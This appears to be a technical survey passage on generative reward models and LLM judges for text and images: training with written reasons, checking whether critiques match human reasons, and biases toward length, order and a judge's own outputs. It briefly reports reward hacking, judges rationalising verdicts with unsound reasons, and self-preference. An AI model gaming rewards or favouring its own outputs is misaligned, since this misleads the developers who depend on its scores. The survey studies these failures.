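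The training data differ even more. EditReward learned from 200,000 pairs, while RationalRewards used 30,000 from the same collection. For generated images, RationalRewards used 50,000 pairs and HPSv3 used about a million. RationalRewards evidently needs far fewer human labels. The researchers point out that it also learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, so the comparison can't show whether writing reasons makes a judge more accurate than a scalar model trained with the same teacher.

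### The same pairs with and without written criteria

Kan and colleagues' judge, RubricRM, writes its own criteria for each request, gives them weights that add up to 1, and describes what each score level means. It then scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion and picks the one with the higher weighted total. They trained it on Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations of human choices, leaving out those whose totals contradicted the choice.

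The researchers also trained the same base models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to name the winner without writing anything first. Both versions used the same pairs and human labels. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the winner-only model and then of the model that writes criteria:

| Benchmark | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, generation | 65.1% → 70.1% | 66.4% → 70.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 68.7% → 72.0% | 71.1% → 73.0% |
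| GenAI-Bench, relabelled by experts | 77.8% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 83.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | 69.2% → 71.5% | 69.2% → 73.8% |
| EditReward's benchmark | 39.4% → 43.6% | 40.8% → 45.0% |
| EditScore's benchmark | 85.4% → 83.3% | 83.9% → 85.1% |

Writing criteria helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 3 points on average. This is better evidence for written reasoning about images than RationalRewards provides. But the explanations came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger judge than either base model, so they may have taught the student things about pictures that a bare label doesn't contain. The winner-only model also compares two images and prints a name, so it isn't a scalar model.

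After imitation, the researchers used GRPO with a more detailed reward than a correct verdict. They fixed the criteria and compared the judge's scores with Gemini's on each one:

reward = w₁b₁φ₁ + w₂b₂φ₂ + … + w_n b_n φ_n

Here w is a criterion's weight. The factor b is 1 minus one eighth of the difference between the judge's score gap and Gemini's. The factor φ is 1 if the judge and Gemini favour the same image, 0.6 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0.1 if they favour different images.

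One request asked for an overhead shot of a writer creating stories. The judge chose the right picture overall but reversed Gemini's ranking of how well the two pictures showed the theme. Gemini scored them 4 and 2 on that criterion, and the judge scored them 2 and 3. The gaps, +2 and −1, differ by 3, so b is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.0625. The other two criteria scored 0.875 each. The theme has a weight of 0.3 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.7, so the reward is 0.63. It would have been 1 if it depended only on choosing the right picture.

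If Gemini's reasons were right, the judge no longer gets a full score in this stage for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The stage added 0.4 to 1.7 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2, much less than imitation did.

The finished 9B models scored 72.0% on generation and 75.4% on editing. Most of their lead over RationalRewards on generation comes from starting with a better model. Before this training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.9%, while Qwen3-VL-8B, the starting model for RationalRewards, scored 59.4%. On editing, about half of the lead comes from the difference in starting models.

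### UnifiedReward-Think, for images and video

*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from UnifiedReward, a judge of images and video that writes little or no reasoning. The new model, UnifiedReward-Think, reasons at length about each candidate, scores it on several qualities and adds up the scores. For a video, these qualities are its match to the caption, its coherence over time and its authenticity.

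Training has three stages. First, GPT-4o compares pairs of generated images without seeing the human choice, and the model learns to imitate 5,000 of its explanations that reached the right verdict. The model then reasons through a much larger set of image and video comparisons and learns from its own correct attempts. The pairs it got wrong go to the third stage, GRPO, where it makes eight attempts per pair, and each attempt earns one point for the right format and one for the right verdict.

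The researchers measured agreement with human labels after each stage, leaving out ties. They also removed the reasoning in two ways, once during training and once only at test time:

| Version | Images, GenAI-Bench | Video, GenAI-Bench | Video, VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 70.9% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO, no reasoning | 71.3% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| After imitating GPT-4o | 68.6% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
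| After learning from its own correct attempts | 72.0% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| After GRPO (UnifiedReward-Think) | 72.5% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | 71.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% |

Training with reasoning beat GRPO without it by 1.2 points on images and by 3.9 and 1.0 on the two video benchmarks. GenAI-Bench has about 1,700 image comparisons, so the image gap is at most about 20 pairs. The version without reasoning also appears to have skipped the GPT-4o examples and the second stage before GRPO, so these differences don't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

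Once the model had learned to reason, asking it for the verdict alone lowered its score by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Wang, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had internalised its reasoning. Extra training on the task could produce the same pattern, as in the fine-tuned Qwen3 judges of text. In either case, a developer who needs many verdicts could skip the written reasoning and lose little.

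The video results are well above those of VideoReward, a scalar model, which scored 73.3% and 73.9%. But UnifiedReward already led VideoReward by 4 and 5 points before it was trained to reason at length, so reasoning can explain only part of the difference. These figures also exclude ties, which were not in UnifiedReward-Think's training data. When the researchers included ties, its direct verdicts on video matched human preferences less often than UnifiedReward's did.

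The image gains may not carry over to newer generators. Kan and colleagues tested a later version built on Qwen3.5-9B. It scored higher than the untrained base model on GenAI-Bench (72.8% against 63.3%) but slightly lower on generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2 (65.5% against 66.3%).

### Preference training can make a model see less well

A reward model can match people's choices between images without accurately recognising what the images show. Su, Wang and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*. To measure visual understanding, they gave reward models an image with one correct and one incorrect description, and counted how often the correct one scored higher. The incorrect description might swap the colours of two objects, reverse their positions or give the wrong number of objects. They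 measured preference accuracy on ImageRewardDB, a set of human comparisons between generated images.

| Model | Preference | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| HPSv3, trained from it | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| VQAScore | 56.8% | 79.2% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 53.6% | 69.6% |

Preference training raised HPSv3's agreement with human preferences by 10.2 points over its base model but lowered its visual understanding score by 12.9 points. The largest drop was on descriptions that swap attributes between objects, where accuracy fell from 95.7% to 72.1%. HPSv3 improved on only one test, counting up to ten, by about a point.

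The likely cause is that two images made for the same request usually differ in style and sharpness as well as in content. If the better-looking one wins often enough, the model can predict the labels from looks, and training does little to reinforce counting objects.

Su and colleagues reproduced the loss in a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, whose visual understanding score fell from 85.4% to 78.4% after training on ImageRewardDB. Updating fewer weights helped only a little, and averaging the old and new weights didn't help. They also tried training the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether an image was a good image of what was requested, instead of adding a reward head. This preserved most of the visual understanding, but the model predicted preferences about 2 points less well. A model that keeps answering in words may therefore forget less, though this one wrote no reasons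 for its answers.

The researchers describe VQAScore and UnifiedReward as reasoning-oriented models that perceive images better but predict preferences less well. Their perception scores are only 2.7 and 0.7 points higher than HPSv3's, and neither result is much evidence about the effect of writing a critique first. VQAScore uses the probability of "yes" as its score, and it had no preference training, which is enough to explain its low agreement with people. UnifiedReward's low agreement may come from having to rate one image at a time in whole numbers.

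UnifiedReward-Think did worst of the five on both tests. It predicted preferences less well than plain CLIP, which scored 57.1%. However, it had been trained only to compare two images, and the tests required it to rate one at a time. To prevent this problem, RationalRewards also trained its model on single-image grades.

Other image judges also do poorly when they score images one at a time. *VIEScore2* (2026) presents a model that explains its scores by pointing to parts of the image. Scoring images one at a time on Multimodal RewardBench 2, the model reached 57.4% accuracy on generation and 54.7% on editing, with half credit for ties. It tied on 415 of the 1,000 generation pairs and 494 of the 1,000 editing pairs. On the rest it was right about 63% and 59% of the time, so ties explain only part of its low scores. In the same test, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 56.6% on generation and 57.9% on editing,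 compared with 59.4% and 61.7% when it saw both images together.

### One picture, two prompts

Su and colleagues changed the data instead of the training method. Their CrossPairs keep the image the same and vary the prompt, so the model has to decide which description fits. To see why this helps, split the score of image x for prompt c into a part a(x) for how good the image looks whatever the prompt, and a part m(x, c) for how well the two match. For an ordinary pair of images A and B, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on

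a(A) − a(B) + m(A, c) − m(B, c)

The model can widen this gap through looks alone. For one image with a right prompt c₁ and a wrong prompt c₂, the looks cancel out and leave

m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂)

Only a better grasp of what the image shows can widen that gap.

CrossPairs needs no new images or human labels. The researchers made its 37,444 pairs from existing datasets about pictures, for example by changing the correct number of objects by one or replacing "left" with "right". They mixed these pairs with 119,765 human comparisons from ImageRewardDB and trained Qwen3-2B with a reward head on the mixture. The model scored 85.3% on visual understanding. Without CrossPairs it scored 78.4%, almost the same as before training. Accuracy improved most on positions and counting, but fell by 4 points on one of the two tests of spatial relations.

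The test has the same format as the training pairs, one image with two descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that format. A check on generated images suggests that the reward model's skill extends beyond it. When the model picked the best of 50 pictures from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% of its picks met requests about objects, colours, positions and numbers, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model.

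The model agreed with human preferences on ImageRewardDB 66.3% of the time, both with and without CrossPairs. More accurate perception helped it check whether images matched requests but did not help it predict the choices in this dataset, either because people cared more about looks or because few of their choices depended on a detail the model had been missing.

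## Whether the written reasons are the right reasons

A judge can pick the output that people prefer and give a bad reason for it. In an example from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and picks answer A for its better structure. A person also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The judge's verdict still counts as correct when its agreement with human preferences is measured.

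When there are only two options, a judge often picks the right one for the wrong reasons. If a judge finds the decisive difference in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. The same paper found that right answers with invalid working were very rare in mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers. When judges compared pairs of answers, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7B version of RM-R1. Training or filtering by the verdict alone, as described earlier, treats these critiques the same as sound ones.

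Luck doesn't explain every correct verdict that comes with unsound reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons that RRM-32B, a published generative reward model, gave on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons with written feedback. RRM-32B picked the preferred answer in 74.7% of pairs, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts had unsound reasons. That is 44% of all pairs, while RRM-32B was wrong on only 25%. Guessing would produce about as many wrong verdicts as correct ones, so the unsound reasons must have led to the right answer more often than chance. Some are probably shortcuts that happen to correlate with quality. In the paper's illustration, a judge picks the sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but praises it for its bulleted list. Gemini may also have rejected some sound reasons.

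Qwen3-14B was about as accurate as RRM-32B on three benchmarks, but only 40.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had unsound reasons. When Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same chatbot, the chatbot improved with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B. This shows that judges with similar accuracy can differ in how useful they are for training. It doesn't prove that the reasons made the difference, because the two judges also differ in size and training.

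### Three properties of a sound critique

A sound critique describes the outputs accurately, matches the reasons people had for their choice, and determines the model's verdict. A critique can meet some of these conditions without the others.

Suppose people prefer web page A because the checkout button on page B doesn't work. One judge picks A for its larger photographs, which may really be larger but aren't why people chose A. Another judge mentions the broken button in its critique but picks A only because A was shown first. This critique is true and matches people's reasons, yet the judge would have picked B if B had been shown first.

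Most of the studies below measure whether a model's critique matches the reasons people give, which only requires comparing two texts. To check whether a critique is true, someone has to inspect the outputs it describes. To check what determined the verdict, researchers have to change the reasoning or the input and see whether the verdict changes.

### Comparing a critique with human feedback

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call the match with people's reasons rationale consistency. They took 250 comparisons from each of HelpSteer3's four domains and had GPT-5 split each piece of human feedback into single, specific claims, leaving out vague remarks. They kept the comparisons with three to seven claims. The judge then lists its five most important reasons before its verdict, and another model scores how well each reason matches each human claim, from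 0 to 1. Each reason can count toward only one claim, so a broad remark can't earn credit for several. The measure is

rationale consistency = average of (matched total / number of human claims)

In one example, a user requested advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called "Tips". The human feedback contains four claims: answer A omits the name, uses hashtags and breaks the length limit, and answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both pick B, as the person did. o3 recovers three of the four claims, including the broken limit, and scores 0.75. o3-mini's reasons are that B labels its advertisements as under 100 characters, uses emojis and separates the versions clearly. These may well be true, but none of them is in the human feedback, so o3-mini scores 0.

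Across 19 models, the best score was only about 0.4. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many of one person's reasons another person would give. People do seem to differ, since Wang and colleagues discarded 143 of the 350 examples in a second test, on creative writing, because the three annotators labeling each one disagreed. The limit of five reasons also caps a judge's score at 0.71 when the feedback contains seven claims.

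Models that reason longer usually give better reasons, but not always. In tests by Lai and colleagues on HelpSteer3, the share of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons was lower for the reasoning versions of GPT-5 (11.7% versus 20.5%) and Qwen3-4B (34.9% versus 44.8%), but higher for that of DeepSeek-V3.2 (29.5% versus 24.9%).

Rationale consistency needs a fixed number of reasons because a judge could otherwise raise its score by listing everything it noticed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a measure that penalises extra claims directly:

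F1 = 2M / (a + h)

F1 is 2M/(a + h), where M is the matched total, a is the number of claims in the judge's critique and h is the number in the human feedback. If the judge makes 6 claims, the person makes 4, and 3 match, F1 is 6/10, or 0.6. If the judge makes 12 claims and still matches only 3, F1 falls to 6/16, or 0.38. The two judges that Li and colleagues trained with their full method scored 0.18 and 0.19. For a critique with 6 claims and feedback with 4, those scores mean about one match.

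### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the judge a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if its main arguments match the person's with an F1 above 0.5. The researchers rejected a bonus for recall, the share of human arguments recovered, because it tended to cause reward hacking. Few datasets include written feedback, so they also trained a scalar model to predict this reward from the critique. They use its predictions as rewards for pairs that have only a label, and keep updating it as the judge changes.

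Under this scheme, a critique that reaches the right verdict by luck still earns most of the reward. Wang and colleagues multiply the two parts instead, so a right verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. The score for the reasons also depends on the order in which the judge gives them. At each matching reason, they calculate the fraction of the judge's reasons that match, up to and including that one. They then add these fractions and divide by the number of human claims. If a person made four claims and the judge matches three, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.69, when the matches are the judge's first, second and fourth reasons, and (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36, when they are its third, fourth and fifth.

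EnGRICH turns human feedback into a checklist. One model learns to write the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and another marks each point as matched, missing or wrong. A key point might be that answer B gives 3,009.6 for 50 × 4.18 × 12, which is actually 2,508. A critique that calls B "less detailed" misses this point, and one that calls B's calculation correct gets it wrong. With m points matched, u missing and e wrong, the critique's score is

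q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 + 0.5q, where q scores the points made in the written critique. If the critique matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong, q is 6/9 and the reward is 1.33. Li and colleagues used 12,000 pairs with human feedback and 48,000 with only a label.

The checklist also helps when all eight of the judge's critiques for a pair pick the wrong output, a case in which GRPO normally provides no training signal. The judge revises one critique using the marked checklist, without being given the preferred output. If the revision picks the preferred output, it replaces the original critique, and the judge can then learn from the pair.

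The judge in *RightDiff* first lists the differences between two outputs and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the request makes them important. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the outputs on each and names a winner. Its reward is

reward = v × (matched total / K)

where v is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and K is the number of claims in a reference list. Only the judge's first K claims count. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

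The matching model also receives the outputs and is instructed to give no credit for a claim that isn't true of them. The reward therefore depends on whether a claim is true, as judged by that model, as well as whether it matches a reference claim. However, a large Qwen model wrote the reference claims. The paper calls them "human-verified", but the procedure it describes only checks that quotations are exact and that the verdict agrees with the human label.

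*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference reasons. Its judge learns to compare two of its own critiques of the same pair, and the critique that led to the right verdict counts as the better one. At test time, the judge writes eight critiques and compares the one it generated with the most confidence against each of the other seven. It then picks the winner by a vote among the verdicts of the critiques it preferred to that one.

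With Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 72.7% to 76.4%, while ordinary reinforcement learning reached 73.5%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 54.3% to 64.5%. The verdicts improved, but these figures don't measure any of the three properties. Training still treats a critique as good if it reaches the right verdict by luck, so Qin and colleagues can't show that the judge learned to recognise sound reasons.

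### Whether better reasons bring better verdicts

Three of the studies report both verdict accuracy and the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons on HelpSteer3. Lai and colleagues trained their judges with a reward of 1 only if the verdict was right and a grading model found that the reasons covered those in a reference critique. In each cell below, the first figure is for training that rewarded only the verdict and the second is for training that also rewarded the reasons:

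| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 72.9% → 73.1% | 44.6% → 34.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 75.5% → 76.3% | 46.9% → 29.2% |
| *RightDiff* | 75.1% → 77.7% | 22.5% → 4.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 76.0% → 77.1% | 34.2% → 28.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Gemma3-12B | 76.7% → 77.7% | 25.8% → 17.1% |

(The judges trained by Li and colleagues used the checklist for revisions in both cases. The studies define unsound reasons differently, so the last column is comparable only within a row.)

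The reasons improved much more than the verdicts. Verdict accuracy rose in every row, but by only 0.2 to 2.6 points. For the judges trained by Li and colleagues, one point is about 13 pairs, so any one of their gains could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues report that rewarding the model's reasons improved accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, while rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. The 14B judge trained by Lai and colleagues gained 3.9 points in accuracy on RewardBench 2 but none on human votes from PPE.

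Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse while its accuracy holds steady. Before reinforcement learning, the judge in *RightDiff* was right on 74.5% of HelpSteer3 pairs and recovered 68.3% of the reference evidence. After training on verdicts alone, its accuracy was 75.1%, but it recovered only 54.1% of the evidence. After training with the full reward, it recovered 79.6%. Qwen3-14B's reasons also got worse when Lai and colleagues trained it on verdicts alone, but the 8B model's reasons hardly changed on HelpSteer3.

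An experiment by Li and colleagues weakens the case that better reasons cause better verdicts. They retrained the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* on two base models. Across seven benchmarks, it averaged 66.3% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 65.9% for training on verdicts alone, and 67.2% with Gemma3-12B, compared with 67.4%. The original paper had reported a consistent improvement over verdict-only training on HelpSteer3 with two other base models. The method may have been less well tuned in the rerun, or it may help less on comparisons unlike those in HelpSteer3.

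The other result comes from a version of EnGRICH in which the model that writes the key points stops learning once the judge's reinforcement learning begins. With Gemma3-12B, 23.0% of this version's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 25.8% when critiques earned no reward. But its average accuracy was lower, at 66.7% rather than 68.2%. A judge's reasons can therefore be closer to people's on one dataset even though it predicts their choices less well overall. The full method had better reasons than either version and a higher average accuracy, 70.3%.

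### Whether the reasons determined the verdict

A critique could match human feedback perfectly and still have no influence on the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested this by changing the metadata labels shown to judges in a summarisation task. If only the label changes, any new fault the judge finds must come from the label. The judges often rationalised in this way, though less so with a more structured reasoning prompt. The study covers only one task and gives no confidence intervals, so it is stronger evidence that judges rationalise than of how often they do.

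For images, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, try to tie the verdict to the reasoning during training. Their judge starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns by GRPO to reason about two images and pick one. A second model, the listener, is the original Qwen model with its weights frozen. It receives the request, the images and the judge's reasoning, but not the judge's final answer. It then gives its own probability, p, for the image that people preferred. The judge's reward is

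reward = f + 0.5v + 0.5 × max(0, p − 0.5)

where f is 1 for the correct format and v is 1 for the right verdict. A correctly formatted, right verdict earns 1.5 if the reasoning leaves the listener undecided, and 1.7 if the listener gives the preferred image a probability of 0.9.

The method is based on a pattern in the ImageReward test results: the further the judge's scores for the two images were from the listener's, the less accurate the judge was. A large disagreement is therefore a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong. It doesn't show that unconvincing reasoning caused the error, because difficult pairs could produce both disagreement and mistakes.

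The listener raised accuracy on ImageReward only from 67.2% to 67.4%. On images from newer generators, where at least 20 people had voted and most agreed, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. The share of answers that contradicted the judge's reasoning fell from 10.1% to 8.3%, as measured with another Qwen model.

Gambashidze and colleagues then replaced each judge's reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking" and asked for the verdict. The judge trained without a listener scored 73%, no worse than with its reasoning, while the judge trained with one fell from 76% to 70%. The reported margin was 1.2 points on each figure, so only the second judge clearly depended on its written reasoning.

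This is the most direct evidence in these studies that training can make a judge's verdict depend on its reasoning. It doesn't show which part of the reasoning mattered, because the researchers removed all of it. A better test would change a single claim, such as which image has the misshapen hand, and check whether the verdict changes. The judge trained with a listener was also slightly worse than the other judge when neither could reason, so some of its dependence on reasoning may come from having become worse at choosing directly.

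### Reasons that persuade are not always true

The listener's reward depends on whether the reasoning moves another model toward the human choice. An invented flaw in the losing image could do this as well as a real one. The listener can check the images and reject an invented flaw, but it started as the same model as the judge and probably misses many of the same details. RationalRewards' check is weaker still because it uses only text.

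A listener's acceptance of a critique is weaker evidence that the critique is true when the listener also accepts many false ones. Suppose 70% of a judge's critiques are true, and a listener accepts 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Then 63% of all critiques are true and accepted and 18% are false and accepted, so an accepted critique has a 78% chance of being true, only 8 points higher than before the check. If the listener accepted true and false critiques equally often, acceptance would be no evidence of truth. Training could also make acceptance less informative over time, because it rewards persuasive false critiques along with true ones.

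Models can be very poor at judging whether the stated reasons are the right ones. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three model judges to rate explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one only 54% to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%.

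The judges also answered a narrower question, which worked much better: whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. On this question, one judge ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 97% of the time. A grader of critiques may likewise do better if asked whether a particular button works than if asked whether the critique is correct in general.

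### When a model grades the reasons

Nearly all the figures for unsound reasons come from another model's reading of the critique, so they include any mistakes that model made. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested three graders on 49 critiques that its researchers had labelled correct or incorrect. Asked directly whether each critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 36, GPT-5 mini on 24 and GPT-4o mini on 13. When they instead compared the critique's main arguments with a person's, they were right on 45, 42 and 36. Human feedback thus made the graders much more accurate, though the best one still made four mistakes.

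Different graders and criteria can also produce very different figures. In that paper, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had flawed critiques. Lai and colleagues reported 12.4% for the same model and dataset. The definitions differ, so both figures could be right, but a single percentage of this kind is weak evidence of how often a judge's reasons are unsound.

Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the reference reasons and to grade all the judges against them. For two of their three datasets, it was told only which answer had won before writing the references, so a judge could fail for giving a different but equally good reason. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the judges, and it performed best. On HelpSteer3, 5.6% of its correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 11.7% for the next-best model. The researchers checked its grading against human annotators,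 which supports its use as a grader, but the comparison still favours a judge that gives the same reasons as the model that wrote the references.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the grader by replacing the Qwen model that matched the claims with DeepSeek-R1. The scores were nearly identical, probably because deciding whether two short claims mean the same thing is fairly easy. Li and colleagues used one company's model to prepare the training checklists and another's to evaluate the critiques, so their judge could not improve its results merely by learning its evaluator's tendencies. In *RightDiff*, the judge was a Qwen model, and Qwen models also matched the claims and wrote the references for both training and the final test. Part of the judge's large improvement in reasons may therefore be closer agreement with other Qwen models rather than with people.

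## Biases toward length, position and a model's own output

A judge that often picks the longer answer isn't necessarily biased, because people often prefer longer answers too. Likewise, a strong model may pick its own answers because they are better. The bias is the amount by which a judge favours such outputs beyond what people do:

excess = share of pairs where the judge picks the output − share where people pick it

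Suppose people and a judge model each compare the judge's own outputs with another model's. If people choose the judge's output in 50% of pairs and the judge chooses it in 62%, the judge's self-preference is 12 percentage points. If people also chose it in 62% of pairs, the judge's self-preference would be zero.

Random mistakes can also produce an excess. If people choose the judge's output in only 30% of pairs, a judge that guesses at random will choose it in 50%, which looks like 20 points of self-preference. Random mistakes can't explain the 12 points in the first example, because people were evenly split there and the mistakes cancel out. In most real tests people are not evenly split, so researchers have to separate self-preference from inaccuracy.

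### Length

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges for verbosity bias with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They padded each answer by repeating the list without adding any content, then asked the judges to compare it with the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. They concluded that all the judges were prone to this bias, though GPT-4 resisted it much better than the others. The judges always called a tie when given two identical answers, so the padding must have caused the failures.

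Padding an answer with repetition is a clean test of length bias because repetition has no value to a reader. Bias is harder to identify in ordinary long answers, which people may also prefer. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reports that answer length on MT-Bench was strongly correlated with win rate for both human labellers and GPT-4. A correlation between length and a judge's verdicts is therefore evidence of bias only if it is stronger than the correlation for people.

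Later tests of length bias make the wrong answer longer. Jayarao and colleagues did this with RewardBench pairs that have a checkable answer, and measured how consistent Qwen3-4B's verdicts were. When the model judged without reasoning, its consistency was 88.3% on the Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, but only 59.5% on Chat Hard. The judge seems less swayed by length when it can check the answer.

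For code, the closest measure of length bias is TRACE's comparison with developers' choices, in which judges gave detailed explanations more weight than developers did. In an experiment by Moon and colleagues, cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), redundant code also swayed judges even though it didn't change what the program did. This bias matters more during training, when a generator can learn to write longer code for a higher score.

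*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. Rewording the same response to make it longer biased their judgments more than changing the order did. The test covers written responses, so it doesn't measure the comparable risk for generated images, which is that a judge rewards extra detail or polish more than people do.

Verbosity bias probably comes from training labels that often favour longer answers. One remedy is to estimate the effect of length by regression and remove it, an approach that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, credit to Dubois and colleagues. In a simple version, the judge's verdicts follow

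P(judge prefers A) = σ(q + γd)

where d is how much longer A is than B, γ is the effect of length, q is everything else, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Setting d to zero gives the verdict the judge would presumably reach if the answers were equally long. Suppose γ is 0.5 per 100 words, and the judge gives A a 73% chance when A is 200 words longer. The sum q + γd is then 1, and length accounts for all of it, so the corrected chance is 50%.

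That correction goes too far if people value some of the extra length. If γ for people is 0.3 per 100 words, only 0.2 of the judge's γ is excess, and removing that leaves A with a 65% chance. A developer needs human labels to know which case applies. Even then, γ may reflect better content if longer answers tend to contain more useful material. The correction may also fail for a different judge, since *Judging the Judges* (2026), an evaluation of remedies for bias, found that verbosity bias varies by model family.

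### Order

Order bias is easier to measure because an output's position has nothing to do with its quality. If a judge sees every pair in both orders, it should pick the first output exactly half the time, whatever people prefer.

The share of verdicts that flip when the order is swapped is a less precise measure of order bias, because it also includes noise. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same output both times in 70 pairs, the first one shown both times in 24, and the second one shown both times in 6. The flip rate is 30%. The judge picked the first output in 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, so the order bias is 9 points above an even 50%. If the 30 flips had split evenly, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the judge would have shown no overall bias toward either position.

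Zheng and colleagues tested for order bias with pairs of similar answers, which they made by running GPT-3.5 twice on each question. Most judges favoured the answer shown first. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that reversing the order of two summaries changed which one GPT-4 preferred in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

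Judges probably rely on position when they can't tell which output is better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Qwen3-4B compared correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems. On easy problems, it was right about 91% of the time when the correct solution came first and 92% when it came second. On hard problems, these figures were 40% and 52%. Qwen3-4B favoured the second position, while Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured the first, so developers can't correct every judge in the same direction.

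The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation. When the two orders produce different winners, Chen and colleagues call a tie, as in MT-Bench, while Panickssery and colleagues average the judge's probabilities. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 65% and A wins. Averaging doesn't help when the judge is almost certain that whichever output comes first is better, because the two probabilities then average to about 50%.

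Discarding inconsistent pairs loses more information, and with Llama 2 it would leave only 11% of the pairs. It also makes a judge look more accurate, as in TRACE, because the discarded pairs tend to be the hard ones. Two judges tested this way may also be scored on different pairs. CriterAlign's order-swap filter loses less information because it discards single criteria rather than whole comparisons.

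The loss is especially costly in best-of-N selection, where many candidates are close in quality and verdicts are most likely to flip.

### A judge's own output

Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether judges favour their own answers. Two studies in 2024 found that some do, and proposed different causes.

Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model to compare its own summaries with those written by people and the other models, choosing the better summary in one task and identifying its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

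The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. With the names swapped, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labelled as their own on one of two datasets, even though the other model or a person had written it. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2 on both, swapping the names made no clear difference.

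The study did not compare the judges' choices with human votes on the same pairs. Its evidence of self-preference is that two models often each preferred their own summaries. If one model prefers its own summaries 70% of the time and the other prefers its own 60%, they can't both match the preferences of the same group of readers. However, the same preferences may shape how a model writes and how it judges, which would produce this pattern even if the model didn't recognize its own writing.

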